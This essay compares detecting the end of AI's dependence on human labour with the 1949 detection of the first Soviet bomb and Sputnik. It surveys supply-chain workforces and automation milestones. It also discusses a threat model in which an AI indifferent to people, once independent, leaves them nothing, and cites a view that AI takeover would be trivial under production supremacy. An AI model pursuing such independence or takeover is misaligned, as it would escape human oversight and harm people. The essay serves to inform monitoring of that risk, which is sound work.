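# Detecting the end of AI dependence on humans, compared with detecting the first Soviet bomb

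## What AI systems still need people for

AI systems depend on people to build, operate and repair the machinery they run on, and it is an open question how anyone would know that this dependence had ended. These workers are in mines, chip factories, power stations and building sites on several continents. Most of them also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI, and nobody seems to keep a list of these workers.

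People who can withhold labour, power or parts have leverage over an AI system that needs them. Mohseni (2026) models this as bargaining in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The AI's independence is a number θ, which runs from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it loses nothing without them). An AI that cared nothing for people would leave them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, because that is what their cooperation is worth to it. At θ = 1 they get nothing, unless they can still damage the AI. Mohseni therefore argues for monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capabilities. The United States had roughly similar leverage from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It expected to lose that monopoly and badly wanted to know when it had. It detected the first Soviet test from radioactive debris in the air.

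A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code, without a person approving each one. Models run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own cooling and electrical equipment. The chips in those computers come from factories called fabs, which etch circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. A humanoid robot has arms, legs and hands roughly like a person's, so it can work in places laid out for people. The AI production chain is the whole system, from mines and machine tools to robots and human staff.

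### From the quartz mine to the chip

One end of the chain is near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies produce high-purity quartz. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, defines this as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. The companies mine the quartz, along with feldspar and mica, from a rock called pegmatite. They crush, wash, scrub and sort the quartz, then treat it physically, chemically and with heat. At least one ships its product overseas for more processing.

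Most of the Spruce Pine quartz goes into crucibles, as the American Ceramic Society explains. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, omits this step from her list of the jobs that machines would have to take over, in which robots mine the quartz and make wafers out of it. The wafer maker melts refined silicon in a crucible at more than 1,400°C, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls it up while rotating it, and the silicon solidifies into a cylinder. A less pure crucible would contaminate the melt. Each crucible works only once, so a plant cut off from the quartz could keep going only until its stock ran out. Spruce Pine supplies roughly 70 to 90 percent of the world's quartz for these crucibles.

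Hurricane Helene shut both companies' mines in 2024. Sibelco, which owns one of them, was lucky. All its employees were safe, and it reported only minor damage. Its people still had to clean up and make repairs, and restoring power was crucial, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens* reported that production resumed a little over ten days after the storm.

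The miners also illustrate a limit in Mohseni's model. A group has leverage over the AI only if the AI cannot get the same thing from somebody else. Goodin found no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most uses. But in April 2025 China announced more than 35 million tons of reserves, and early tests reportedly gave a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 percent, against more than 99.999 percent at Spruce Pine. If Chinese refiners matched Spruce Pine's purity, the North Carolina miners would lose their leverage, even though AI would still depend on human miners as much as before.

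Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, adds gallium, germanium, rare earths and copper to quartz as materials AI needs. A single very large data centre site can hold almost as much copper as a medium-sized mine produces in a year. China refines 80 to 90 percent of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. Neel, in *The Planetary Factory*, lists some of the people who work at this end of the supply chain: equipment operators in the bauxite mines of Guinea and Australia, debt-bonded cobalt miners at Kolwezi in the Congo, and rural migrants in the aluminium smelters of Yunnan. An online map by Globaia marks about 400 places along the chain.

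Chip factories have far more machinery per worker than mines do, but they still need many workers. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* describes three groups: engineers and scientists, experienced technicians who maintain the tools and the building, and production-line staff, whose skills are often job-specific and hard to learn through formal education. In CSET's view, a factory cannot operate at scale without a steady supply of these workers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, is already short of people for its new plants, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. In June 2026, TSMC's chairman said he worried about a future lack of engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reported.

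Employment in U.S. chip and electronic component factories fell from about 401,000 in early 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to official statistics cited in AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). The report attributes the fall partly to rising productivity. Yet McKinsey and two industry bodies estimate that the industry will need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians, according to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*.

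Some of what chip workers know is not written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again, because only the people who tend a particular machine know the settings that keep it working properly. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the jobs would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the missing parts by reading and by trial and error. Both answers are about future systems, and today's chip factories still need their staff.

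### Buildings and power

Finished chips go into servers, the rack-mounted computers that fill a data centre, and people have to construct the building that houses them. The first site in Stargate, the programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025, is in Abilene, Texas. About 8,000 people have worked 20 million hours at the first campus there, according to an Oracle figure in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation into injuries. Jobs in the accident reports include guiding an excavator, uncrating heavy glass panels, insulating pipe from a ladder and delivering concrete.

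Twenty million hours is about 10,000 years of full-time work. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that the finished site will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. That works out to a little over eight person-years per megawatt, and some of the work is still to be done. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a labour forecast from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes about five person-years per megawatt of data centre, including some 1,800 hours of electricians' time. CSIS adds another six person-years for each megawatt of new generating capacity, and Abilene has its own turbines, so the two estimates may not be far apart.

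CSIS expects AI construction to require between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled tradespeople in the United States by 2030, depending on how long the boom lasts. An apprenticeship takes four to five years. Employers around Abilene are already under strain. One local company lost 42 workers in a single day, and one electrician said data centre jobs paid at least triple what he could offer, according to a CNBC report cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). At Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico, Oracle (2026) counted more than 2,700 construction workers, including pipefitters, welders, plumbers, electricians and heavy-equipment operators.

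Most of these people leave once the building is finished. Construction Owners reported an estimate of about 6,000 workers at Abilene during construction and 300 permanent jobs afterwards. The permanent staff are data centre technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers, according to an early description by the developer in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Equinix, a large operator, says in *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026) that thousands of such people are on duty around the clock across its sites, looking after electrical systems, cooling and networks. More than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reported difficulty finding qualified candidates.

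Based on the Abilene figures, running a data centre takes about a twentieth as many people as building one. A few hundred capable robots might be enough to staff a finished site, but they would still need spare parts and replacement chips from the rest of the supply chain, and building a second site would take the equivalent of several thousand builders.

Electricity requires by far the largest workforce. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the energy sector employed 76 million people worldwide in 2024, and electricity has overtaken fuel supply as its largest employer. More than half of all energy workers are in what the agency calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers. They build, operate and repair the plants and lines.

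### What AI does alone in late 2026

In software, AI agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research that goes into new models. In 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI was very close to being able to make at least some progress in AI research without people. Her best guess was that a laboratory staffed only by agents would still come to a halt within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI could already do this.

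Nothing comparable is true of mining, wiring or plumbing. In the same post, Cotra observes that removing the people from any major sector still cuts its output by 100 percent. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but without farmers it would also produce nothing. The IEA found that AI was helping energy firms with permits, safety and training but doing little to reduce the need for manual technical workers. The agency's main explanation is that current AI is badly suited to the tasks, though slow adoption is also partly responsible, since energy firms have fewer AI specialists than technology or finance companies.

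Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates for closing the gap. Manufacturers already make them in the thousands, but Cotra, who expects fast progress, concedes that they are "not very useful right now". She suspects the problem is mostly their software. Lee attributes more of it to the hardware, citing hands that lack a human sense of touch, short battery life, and joints that wear out and have to go back to the factory. If software is the main obstacle, better models could suddenly make existing robots useful. If hardware is, physical work will lag behind no matter how capable the models become.

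Lee also expects most jobs to keep going to cheap specialised machines, each with a person beside it to bring it parts or fix it when it jams. Such automation can do 99 percent of a task and still need a person at every site.

### How many people that makes

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but says she does not know the number. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the figure shrinks. No full count appears to exist. The closest substitutes are workforce totals for whole industries, such as the IEA's figure. The SEMI Foundation, the training arm of the chip industry's trade association, puts that industry's workforce at 2.6 million, apparently worldwide. Mission Critical reported an old Uptime Institute forecast that data centres would need nearly 2.3 million staff by 2025.

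Most of these people do not work for AI's benefit, and there is no clean way to work out AI's share. In its *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, Deloitte expects generative AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's 2026 revenue from fewer than 20 million units, out of roughly a trillion chips sold in a year. (Deloitte calls this 0.2 percent of volume, but its own figures give about 0.002 percent.) Dividing the chip workforce by revenue assigns 1.3 million people to AI, while dividing it by units assigns about fifty, which is implausibly few. The table uses AI's share of revenue for chips and, for energy, data centres' share of world electricity, which Van de Graaf puts at 1.5 percent.

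| Workforce | Whole industry | Rough share for AI | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76 million | 1.1 million, by electricity use | IEA |
| Chips | 2.6 million | 1.3 million, by revenue | SEMI Foundation |
| Data centres | 2.3 million (forecast) | up to 2.3 million | Mission Critical |

The shares add up to less than five million and the full totals to about 81 million. Cotra's guess lies between the two, well above the lower sum, and this is about all the support these figures can give it. The lower sum surely understates the need, because a power grid cannot run on 1.5 percent of its line workers. Lee similarly points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if machines can do nearly all of the job.

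The IEA's energy job totals also exclude the workers who make the steel for a power plant and the staff of the shops and restaurants in a new mining town. A count of the people AI needs would have to include the steelworkers and, as long as the miners are human, probably some of the restaurant staff.

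## How the 1949 Soviet test and Sputnik became known

American analysts in the late 1940s were also trying to measure a production system they could not see into. They judged the Soviet atomic project largely by how much uranium it seemed to have, and their most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late. The United States still learned of the bomb within about three weeks of the test, because its Air Force had begun collecting dust from the upper air.

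Warning means forecasting an event, while detection means finding out that it has happened. For the first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, warning failed but detection worked. Warning was fairly good before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and detecting the satellite took little more than a radio receiver.

### A network built ahead of the bomb

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, began asking what the armed services were doing to detect a Soviet atomic test. "Hell! We must be doing it!" said James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. A few telephone calls established that they were not. Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, had already asked about detection instruments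 in September 1946, according to the main account of the programme, which Doyle Northrup, the programme's former technical director, wrote with Rock for the CIA's classified journal.

On 16 September 1947, Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The order came with no money and no priority. The Air Force, which became a separate service two days later, set up a secret office called AFOAT-1 for the job.

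An atomic explosion shakes the ground, sends a pressure wave through the air and throws up radioactive debris. It was unclear which of these could be detected from thousands of miles away. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime work on the American bomb, doubted that debris could reveal a test. He thought the particles from a high burst would be too few and too small to catch, and he called the programme "nonsense". Frederick Henriques, chief scientist at Tracerlab, a young Boston firm that made radiation instruments, disagreed. After doing the calculation in March 1948, he concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense as it cooled, and that the particles might well be large enough for a filter to trap.

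The U.S. Air Force tried out ways of detecting nuclear explosions during Operation Sandstone, a series of American bomb tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in April and May 1948. Because it knew when and where each bomb would go off, it could check which instruments detected the explosion. Seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly. Paper filters mounted on the outside of aircraft did well, catching usable amounts of debris thousands of miles from the explosions, including tiny, perfect metal spheres. The Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam*, which covers the detection trials, has a volume on airborne filters alone. Weather observations also indicated where over the Pacific a plane could intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union.

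By April 1949 modified B-29 bombers were flying two missions a day from Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and one to Japan. Every three hours the crew depressurised the plane and put in a fresh sheet of filter paper, though they had not been told what it was for. Technicians checked the papers with a Geiger counter after landing, and a reading above 100 counts a minute set off an alert. The office treated every alert as a possible bomb until it found another explanation.

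AFOAT-1 had 111 false alarms before September 1949. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, attributes them all to natural events such as earthquakes, and Invention & Technology mentions volcanoes. Northrup and Rock recall that some suspicious readings came from certain B-29s, which kept returning radioactive because they had flown too close to the explosions at Eniwetok. The false alarms were good practice for Tracerlab's chemists. On 1 August 1949, after a year of this experience, AFOAT-1 lowered the alert level for aircraft filters from 100 counts to 50.

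### Alert 112

On Saturday 3 September 1949, a weather plane landed in Alaska after a routine flight from Japan. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet over the North Pacific, gave 85 counts a minute, and a companion paper gave 153. Invention & Technology puts the first reading at four times the alert level, but by Northrup and Rock's figures it was 1.7 times. Under the rule in force until the end of July, the first paper would not have raised an alert, but the second and many later ones would have. The lower threshold therefore probably sped up the discovery only slightly.

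The staff in Washington found it hard to believe that this was a bomb. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test. But staff in Alaska kept measuring the paper through the Labor Day weekend, and its radioactivity was fading like that of fresh fission products, the fragments left when uranium or plutonium atoms split.

AFOAT-1 sent more planes, from Alaska to Hawaii on the Sunday and from California to Alaska on the Monday, to find out whether the first one had passed through the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. When the cloud headed for Scotland, Washington told the British, who sent up their own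 planes and also found traces. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr thinks it might have missed important evidence.

On 9 September Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told President Truman in a memo that there had been "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) reports that the memo also left open the possibility that the contamination came from a volcano that had erupted in northern Japan on 2 September, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant.

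Tracerlab's chemists could tell a bomb's debris from a reactor's by working out when the material had formed. They dissolved the filters and separated out isotopes, variants of elements that decay at different, known rates. If an explosion produces two isotopes in a ratio R₀, and their decay rates are λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio after a time t is R₀e^(−(λ₁−λ₂)t). The chemists knew R₀ and the decay rates, so they could measure the new ratio and solve for t. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days, while cerium-144 takes most of a year, so the ratio of barium to cerium roughly halves in the first fortnight. Tracerlab calculated a formation date for each of several isotopes. The dates would all match only if the material came from a bomb, which makes its fission products all at once, whereas a reactor builds them up over weeks or months.

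From the debris, Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was an hour off. Other laboratories' estimates were less exact but consistent with that date. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, could say only that the material was probably no more than a month old. The debris contained plutonium and uranium in a combination that indicated a plutonium bomb inside a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

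A second, far cheaper line of evidence came from rainwater. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes how they and their colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory noticed that a rooftop detector registered more radiation whenever it rained, because rain washes particles out of the air. Their chemists concentrated the radioactive material from large tanks of rainwater using aluminium sulphate, which Washington's reservoirs used to make suspended dirt clump together and sink. By April 1949 they had clean aluminium roofs ready to collect rain in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. The Kodiak detector gave a strong signal in the rain between 6 and 17 September, and the samples yielded tens of thousands of counts a minute. The Navy group had asked for $80,000 for a network of these stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its aircraft.

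Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, chaired a panel to review the evidence, with Oppenheimer as a member. On 20 September the panel reported that the findings were consistent with an atomic bomb of much the same nuclear composition as the first American one. On 23 September officials were still discussing the wording and timing of an announcement, and some wanted a few more days of chemical analysis, when the president's press secretary learned by telephone that a rumour of the test had got out and would be public within an hour. Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He did not give the date or explain how he knew.

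### What nearly went wrong

The network had been short of money from the start. AFOAT-1's first research programme came to $30 million, which its overseers cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. The Research and Development Board controlled such budgets across the armed services. Its atomic energy committee, under Oppenheimer, would fund little beyond studies of how to tell explosions from earthquakes and debris sampling, which later detected the 1949 test.

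The programme's worst moment came after the bomb had gone off. A panel that the board had appointed in the spring of 1949 to study the programme now recommended winding down the research and cutting the year's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. On 16 September, with planes still bringing back samples, the board ordered a halt to further spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because of what the filters had collected. It is hard to judge how much damage the order would have done a month earlier, since the weather planes might have kept flying but Tracerlab had to be paid for its work.

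The Navy had already given up most of its ground network. Before Sandstone it had about 75 radiation detectors at universities, naval stations and government sites. Many picked up little, partly because of the winds, and by September 1948 the Navy had decided to keep only the ones at its own stations. Friedman and colleagues believe that most of the American detectors would have registered the Soviet test.

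Analysts searched the seismic and acoustic records and at first found nothing. Once they knew from the debris on the filters roughly when the explosion had happened, they re-examined the records closely and found weak sound signals at two stations. From those signals they placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, which they could not do from the debris, and estimated its size at about 20 kilotons.

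Soviet leaders wanted to keep the bomb secret because they feared that news of it would spur the Americans to build more weapons. Burr explains that they did not know Washington had a detection system. Their ignorance made the test easier to detect, and they learned how the system worked only later, from spies in the British Embassy. New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* carried their reply to Truman, issued through the official news agency, TASS. The reply suggested that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting for canals, mines and power stations, and added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947.

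Officials in Washington replied that American instruments would have detected any earlier test. This was somewhat overstated, since routine flights had begun only that spring, but the Navy chemists had some evidence for it. In July 1948 they had sent a colleague to sample pond water on Kodiak and at the far end of the Aleutian Islands, and he found no fission products. They took this to mean that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the open air for several years.

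### Why the forecasts were wrong

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them through the files. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion. Burr found that a CIA paper dated 20 September 1949, the same day as the Bush panel's letter, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

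The CIA told Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that it was still impossible to determine the project's exact status, and that the agency had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. The American timetable did not account for the secrets the Soviet Union had stolen from the United States, the German scientists it had recruited, or its knowledge that a bomb would work.

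The analysts also trusted their uranium figures too much. From prewar geological surveys they concluded that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. Then a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium, and a source at the plant later produced shipping papers that traced some of it to a Soviet uranium works. That much calcium could have yielded 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noted that a programme of this size would need more ore than they believed the Soviet Union had, but they kept their ore estimate.

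Steury offers several reasons for this. The analysts were physicists and engineers who may have been uneasy with reports from spies, and their office was mostly busy with other matters, such as the Berlin blockade. They saw the ore figure as hard data and the calcium evidence as gossip, and when the calcium measurement contradicted their model, they discarded the measurement.

In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He could say so because the CIA's estimate gave two dates. The bomb came about ten months before the first, mid-1950, and almost four years before the probable date, mid-1953. *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) gives the gap as one to four years. Senator Eugene Millikin called the error a "very bad mis-estimate", which seems fairer than Hillenkoetter's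 description, since most people plan around the probable date.

### Sputnik

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that nearly 70 countries had planned for July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced shortly afterwards that it would do the same. That December the CIA concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, its most formal kind of forecast, that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958. A new estimate in March 1957 moved the date up to 1957.

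The CIA did not know exactly when Sputnik would be launched. In April 1957 its analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but could not tell whether it would be a satellite or a long-range missile. Allen Dulles, by then the agency's director, wrote in July that his information on the timing was "very sketchy". That month a Soviet scientist let slip that the launch would come in September or October. A CIA report on 30 September gave the impression that it was still some way off, but Sputnik was launched on 4 October.

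Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, that an event is likely within a certain period, from tactical warning, which gives the day. President Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik, though this was partly luck. The CIA admitted in a 1958 review that its estimates had given 1957 as the year the Soviets could launch a satellite but had never predicted that they would.

Sputnik was easy to detect. It was a 22-inch sphere that broadcast a steady beep on two radio frequencies and circled the Earth about every 100 minutes. When someone at a 1956 conference asked Soviet delegates whether they would announce the launch date, the delegates answered that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes.

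The United States verified Sputnik easily, largely because of its radio beep. Six weeks earlier, it had been unable to verify the first successful flight of the Soviet Union's new intercontinental missile, a version of which carried Sputnik. The missile flew on 21 August 1957, and TASS announced the flight five days later. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about it, the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny that it had happened.

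Sputnik shocked the American public, and newspapers accused the CIA of having been asleep, although the agency had briefed the president and a few senior members of Congress. Secrecy explains only part of the reaction, because the Soviet plan had been public since 1955 and a Soviet scientist had told the press in the summer of 1957 that the launch was months away. People were mainly frightened that a rocket able to lift a satellite might also carry a bomb to America. Eisenhower's advisers had made that point to him, and had told him repeatedly since 1954 that being first would bring great prestige. He chose a more scientific satellite on a rocket that would not be ready until 1958. Few people believed him when he said, five days after the launch, that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

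### Five conditions for detection

The detection of 1949 depended on at least five conditions, and none of them was a correct forecast.

The first Soviet bomb was detectable because it exploded at a particular moment and produced debris. The Americans either missed the more gradual parts of the Soviet project or were unconvinced by the evidence for them. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) inferred from the explosion that at least one Soviet reactor must have been making plutonium since about October 1948, which the Americans had missed for most of a year. If a state had built bombs without testing them, there would have been no debris for the filters to collect. The end of AI's dependence on people may also not happen at a single moment.

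The explosion also left a signature, or measurable physical trace, which the wind carried out of the country, so American planes did not have to enter Soviet airspace to detect it. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, both sides tested underground, and airborne filters lost most of their value.

The Americans also knew from their own bombs which isotopes a bomb makes, in what proportions and how fast each decays, so they could rule out a volcano or a leaking reactor. American experience was very useful to the chemists because plutonium splits in the same way in Kazakhstan as in New Mexico. The CIA's forecasters had gone wrong by using the American schedule to predict the Soviet one, although the two had no reason to match.

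The sensors had to be in place before the test because debris disperses and short-lived isotopes decay. Months of routine flights had also shown AFOAT-1 what normal readings looked like. Inaccurate forecasts nearly ruined this preparation. Northrup and Rock ask how a detection service came to be running two years before officials expected there to be anything to detect. The forecasts were a reasonable ground for cutting the service's budget, and the board repeatedly cut it.

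Finally, somebody had the job of watching for a Soviet test. Nobody had that job before Eisenhower's order of September 1947, though the Navy Secretary had assumed that somebody did. Strauss persuaded him with a threat. If the armed services would not do it, the Atomic Energy Commission would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots, and Congress would then find out that nobody had been watching.

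## What would count as no longer needing people

The chemists who analysed the debris in 1949 knew what a bomb leaves behind. Anyone watching for the end of AI's dependence on people would need a similarly definite idea of what to look for, and the usual milestones do not supply one. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and by early 2026 commentators were already arguing over whether a model then on sale met that definition. A system could meet it and still depend on people for physical work such as electrical repairs.

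Cotra proposes a more concrete milestone, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. The population would count as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, its AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

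Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until the AIs run into hard physical limits, which could take a very long time. Until then, they would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She also expects them to design much more capable successors, but leaves this out of the definition because she wants a minimal threshold, though even that threshold is high.

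### Operating, repairing and expanding

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on a design for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, distinguished several things such a machine might do. In production, it turns inputs into useful output without changing itself. In repair, it fixes itself, and may replace its own parts, without becoming larger or more complex. In growth, it adds to its own mass, and in replication, it builds a complete copy of itself. For the AI production chain, three abilities cover most of this: operating the equipment, repairing or replacing it, and expanding it.

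An equation for the machinery of a space settlement, from Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, shows how the three are related. In simplified form, let K be the stock of working equipment, u the share of that stock that the equipment itself can rebuild in a year, and δ the share that wears out for good in a year. Then the stock grows at the rate

(dK/dt) / K = u − δ.

An industry that can run its equipment but not build more has u = 0. In Turyshev's reference settlement, δ is about 5 percent a year, so such an industry would lose half its equipment in roughly 14 years. If u equals δ, the industry can replace what wears out and stay the same size, and if u is greater than δ, it can grow. Turyshev adds that the condition must hold for each essential kind of equipment, since a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of motors.

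An AI population that stayed the same size forever would fail Cotra's definition, although it would not need people. In practice, a population that could maintain itself could probably also grow. Chips wear out, so long-term repair requires wafers, quartz and a chip factory, and a factory that can make a replacement chip can usually make an additional one. The gap between operating and repairing is much wider, because operating takes a finished site and a supply of power, while repairing eventually takes nearly everything needed to produce them.

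Cotra points out that the AIs could also start expanding without new equipment, by making their own code more efficient so that more copies of them fit on the same chips. That would eventually stop working, and they would then need to mine, manufacture and build.

### Ability and deployment

Self-sufficiency depends on where people have put AI to work as well as on what AI can do. Cotra imagines that AI could direct robots well enough to build and maintain power plants, but human crews still did the work. If everyone then died, the AIs would have to build and distribute robots quickly to keep the grid running, though she allows that they might find a creative solution.

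Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate once AI can do the work, and doubts that anything would delay them by more than a couple of years. Her reasons are that the industry is not highly regulated, is keen on new technology and already automates as much of its own research as it can. AI companies could also take over any part of the supply chain that lagged behind.

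This argument is more convincing for AI laboratories and chip designers than for the rest of the chain. Electricity grids and mines are heavily regulated, and the IEA has found that energy firms are short of AI specialists. An AI company can bypass the grid by installing its own turbines, as at Abilene, but doing the same for every mine and smelter would be much harder.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

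In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three steps in the automation of any sector. Y(H, M) is what the sector produces with its people H and its machines M, including AI. The sector reaches adequacy when the machines alone can produce something, so Y(0, M) > 0. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would, so Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0). It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, so Y(0, M) > Y(H, M).

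Farming has not reached adequacy, because it still produces nothing without people. Cotra thinks losing the machines would cut yields by well over 90 percent. The losses from removing people and from removing machines add up to far more than 100 percent because each makes the other more productive. Chess has reached supremacy. A person playing alongside a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move, so the person needs food without improving the play.

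Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity, and admits that the 25 percent figure was arbitrary.

She applies the three steps to AI research and to the AI production chain, which gives six milestones. She expects the research milestones to come first. At research parity, AI would in effect have millions of researchers, compared with thousands today. The systems that emerged from research supremacy would probably learn new skills, such as operating robots or making chips, from far less data than current systems need. After that, she thinks, progress in AI production would depend mainly on how fast companies could install AI and build robots for it to use.

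Under production supremacy, people would be worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an outsider could verify, such as mining ore or sending an object into space. Every country would rely on an automated military, and Cotra thinks it would be trivial for AI to take over. She places production supremacy well past the point where AI becomes barely self-sufficient.

Production adequacy may fall short of self-sufficiency. Machines that rebuilt 2 percent of their equipment a year while 5 percent wore out would be adequate, since they produce something without people, but they would lose half their equipment in about 23 years and eventually stop. Self-sufficiency requires output to keep up with wear, but not to match what people could produce, so AI could become self-sufficient well before it reached production parity.

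### Closure

Engineers faced a similar problem when they planned factories for the Moon, where workers would be extremely expensive. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a 1980 NASA summer study in which one team designed a lunar factory that would start from a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself. Its robots would mine and pave, and its plant would refine lunar soil, make parts and assemble them.

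The team's central problem was closure, the degree to which a system makes everything it needs to maintain and copy itself. Matter closure means it can obtain and process all the materials. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form. Information closure means it can control every process itself, so a lunar factory with supervisors on Earth would have only partial information closure. Parts closure means it can make every one of its own parts, which it must do to copy itself fully. It must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

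A closed system in this sense still takes in sunlight and ore. Using quartz from Spruce Pine would not make an AI population dependent on people if its own robots mined the quartz.

Designers reach parts closure by adding machines that make the missing parts, but those machines have parts of their own, which other machines must make. Suppose each part requires r new kinds of part on average. A design with n parts then grows to n(1 + r + r² + …). If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. If r is less than 1, the total is n/(1 − r), so a design with r = 0.9 grows to ten times as many parts as it started with. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that the list must end somewhere, because the world's industrial economy already makes all its own machines, but they did not know how small such an economy could be.

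Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that a system could reach 90 to 96 percent closure for particular products. Engineers called the parts it still had to import "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs in small quantities but cannot make. They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to manufacture. A system's Tukey ratio is the share of its total input, by mass, that it has to import, so a fully closed system has a ratio of zero.

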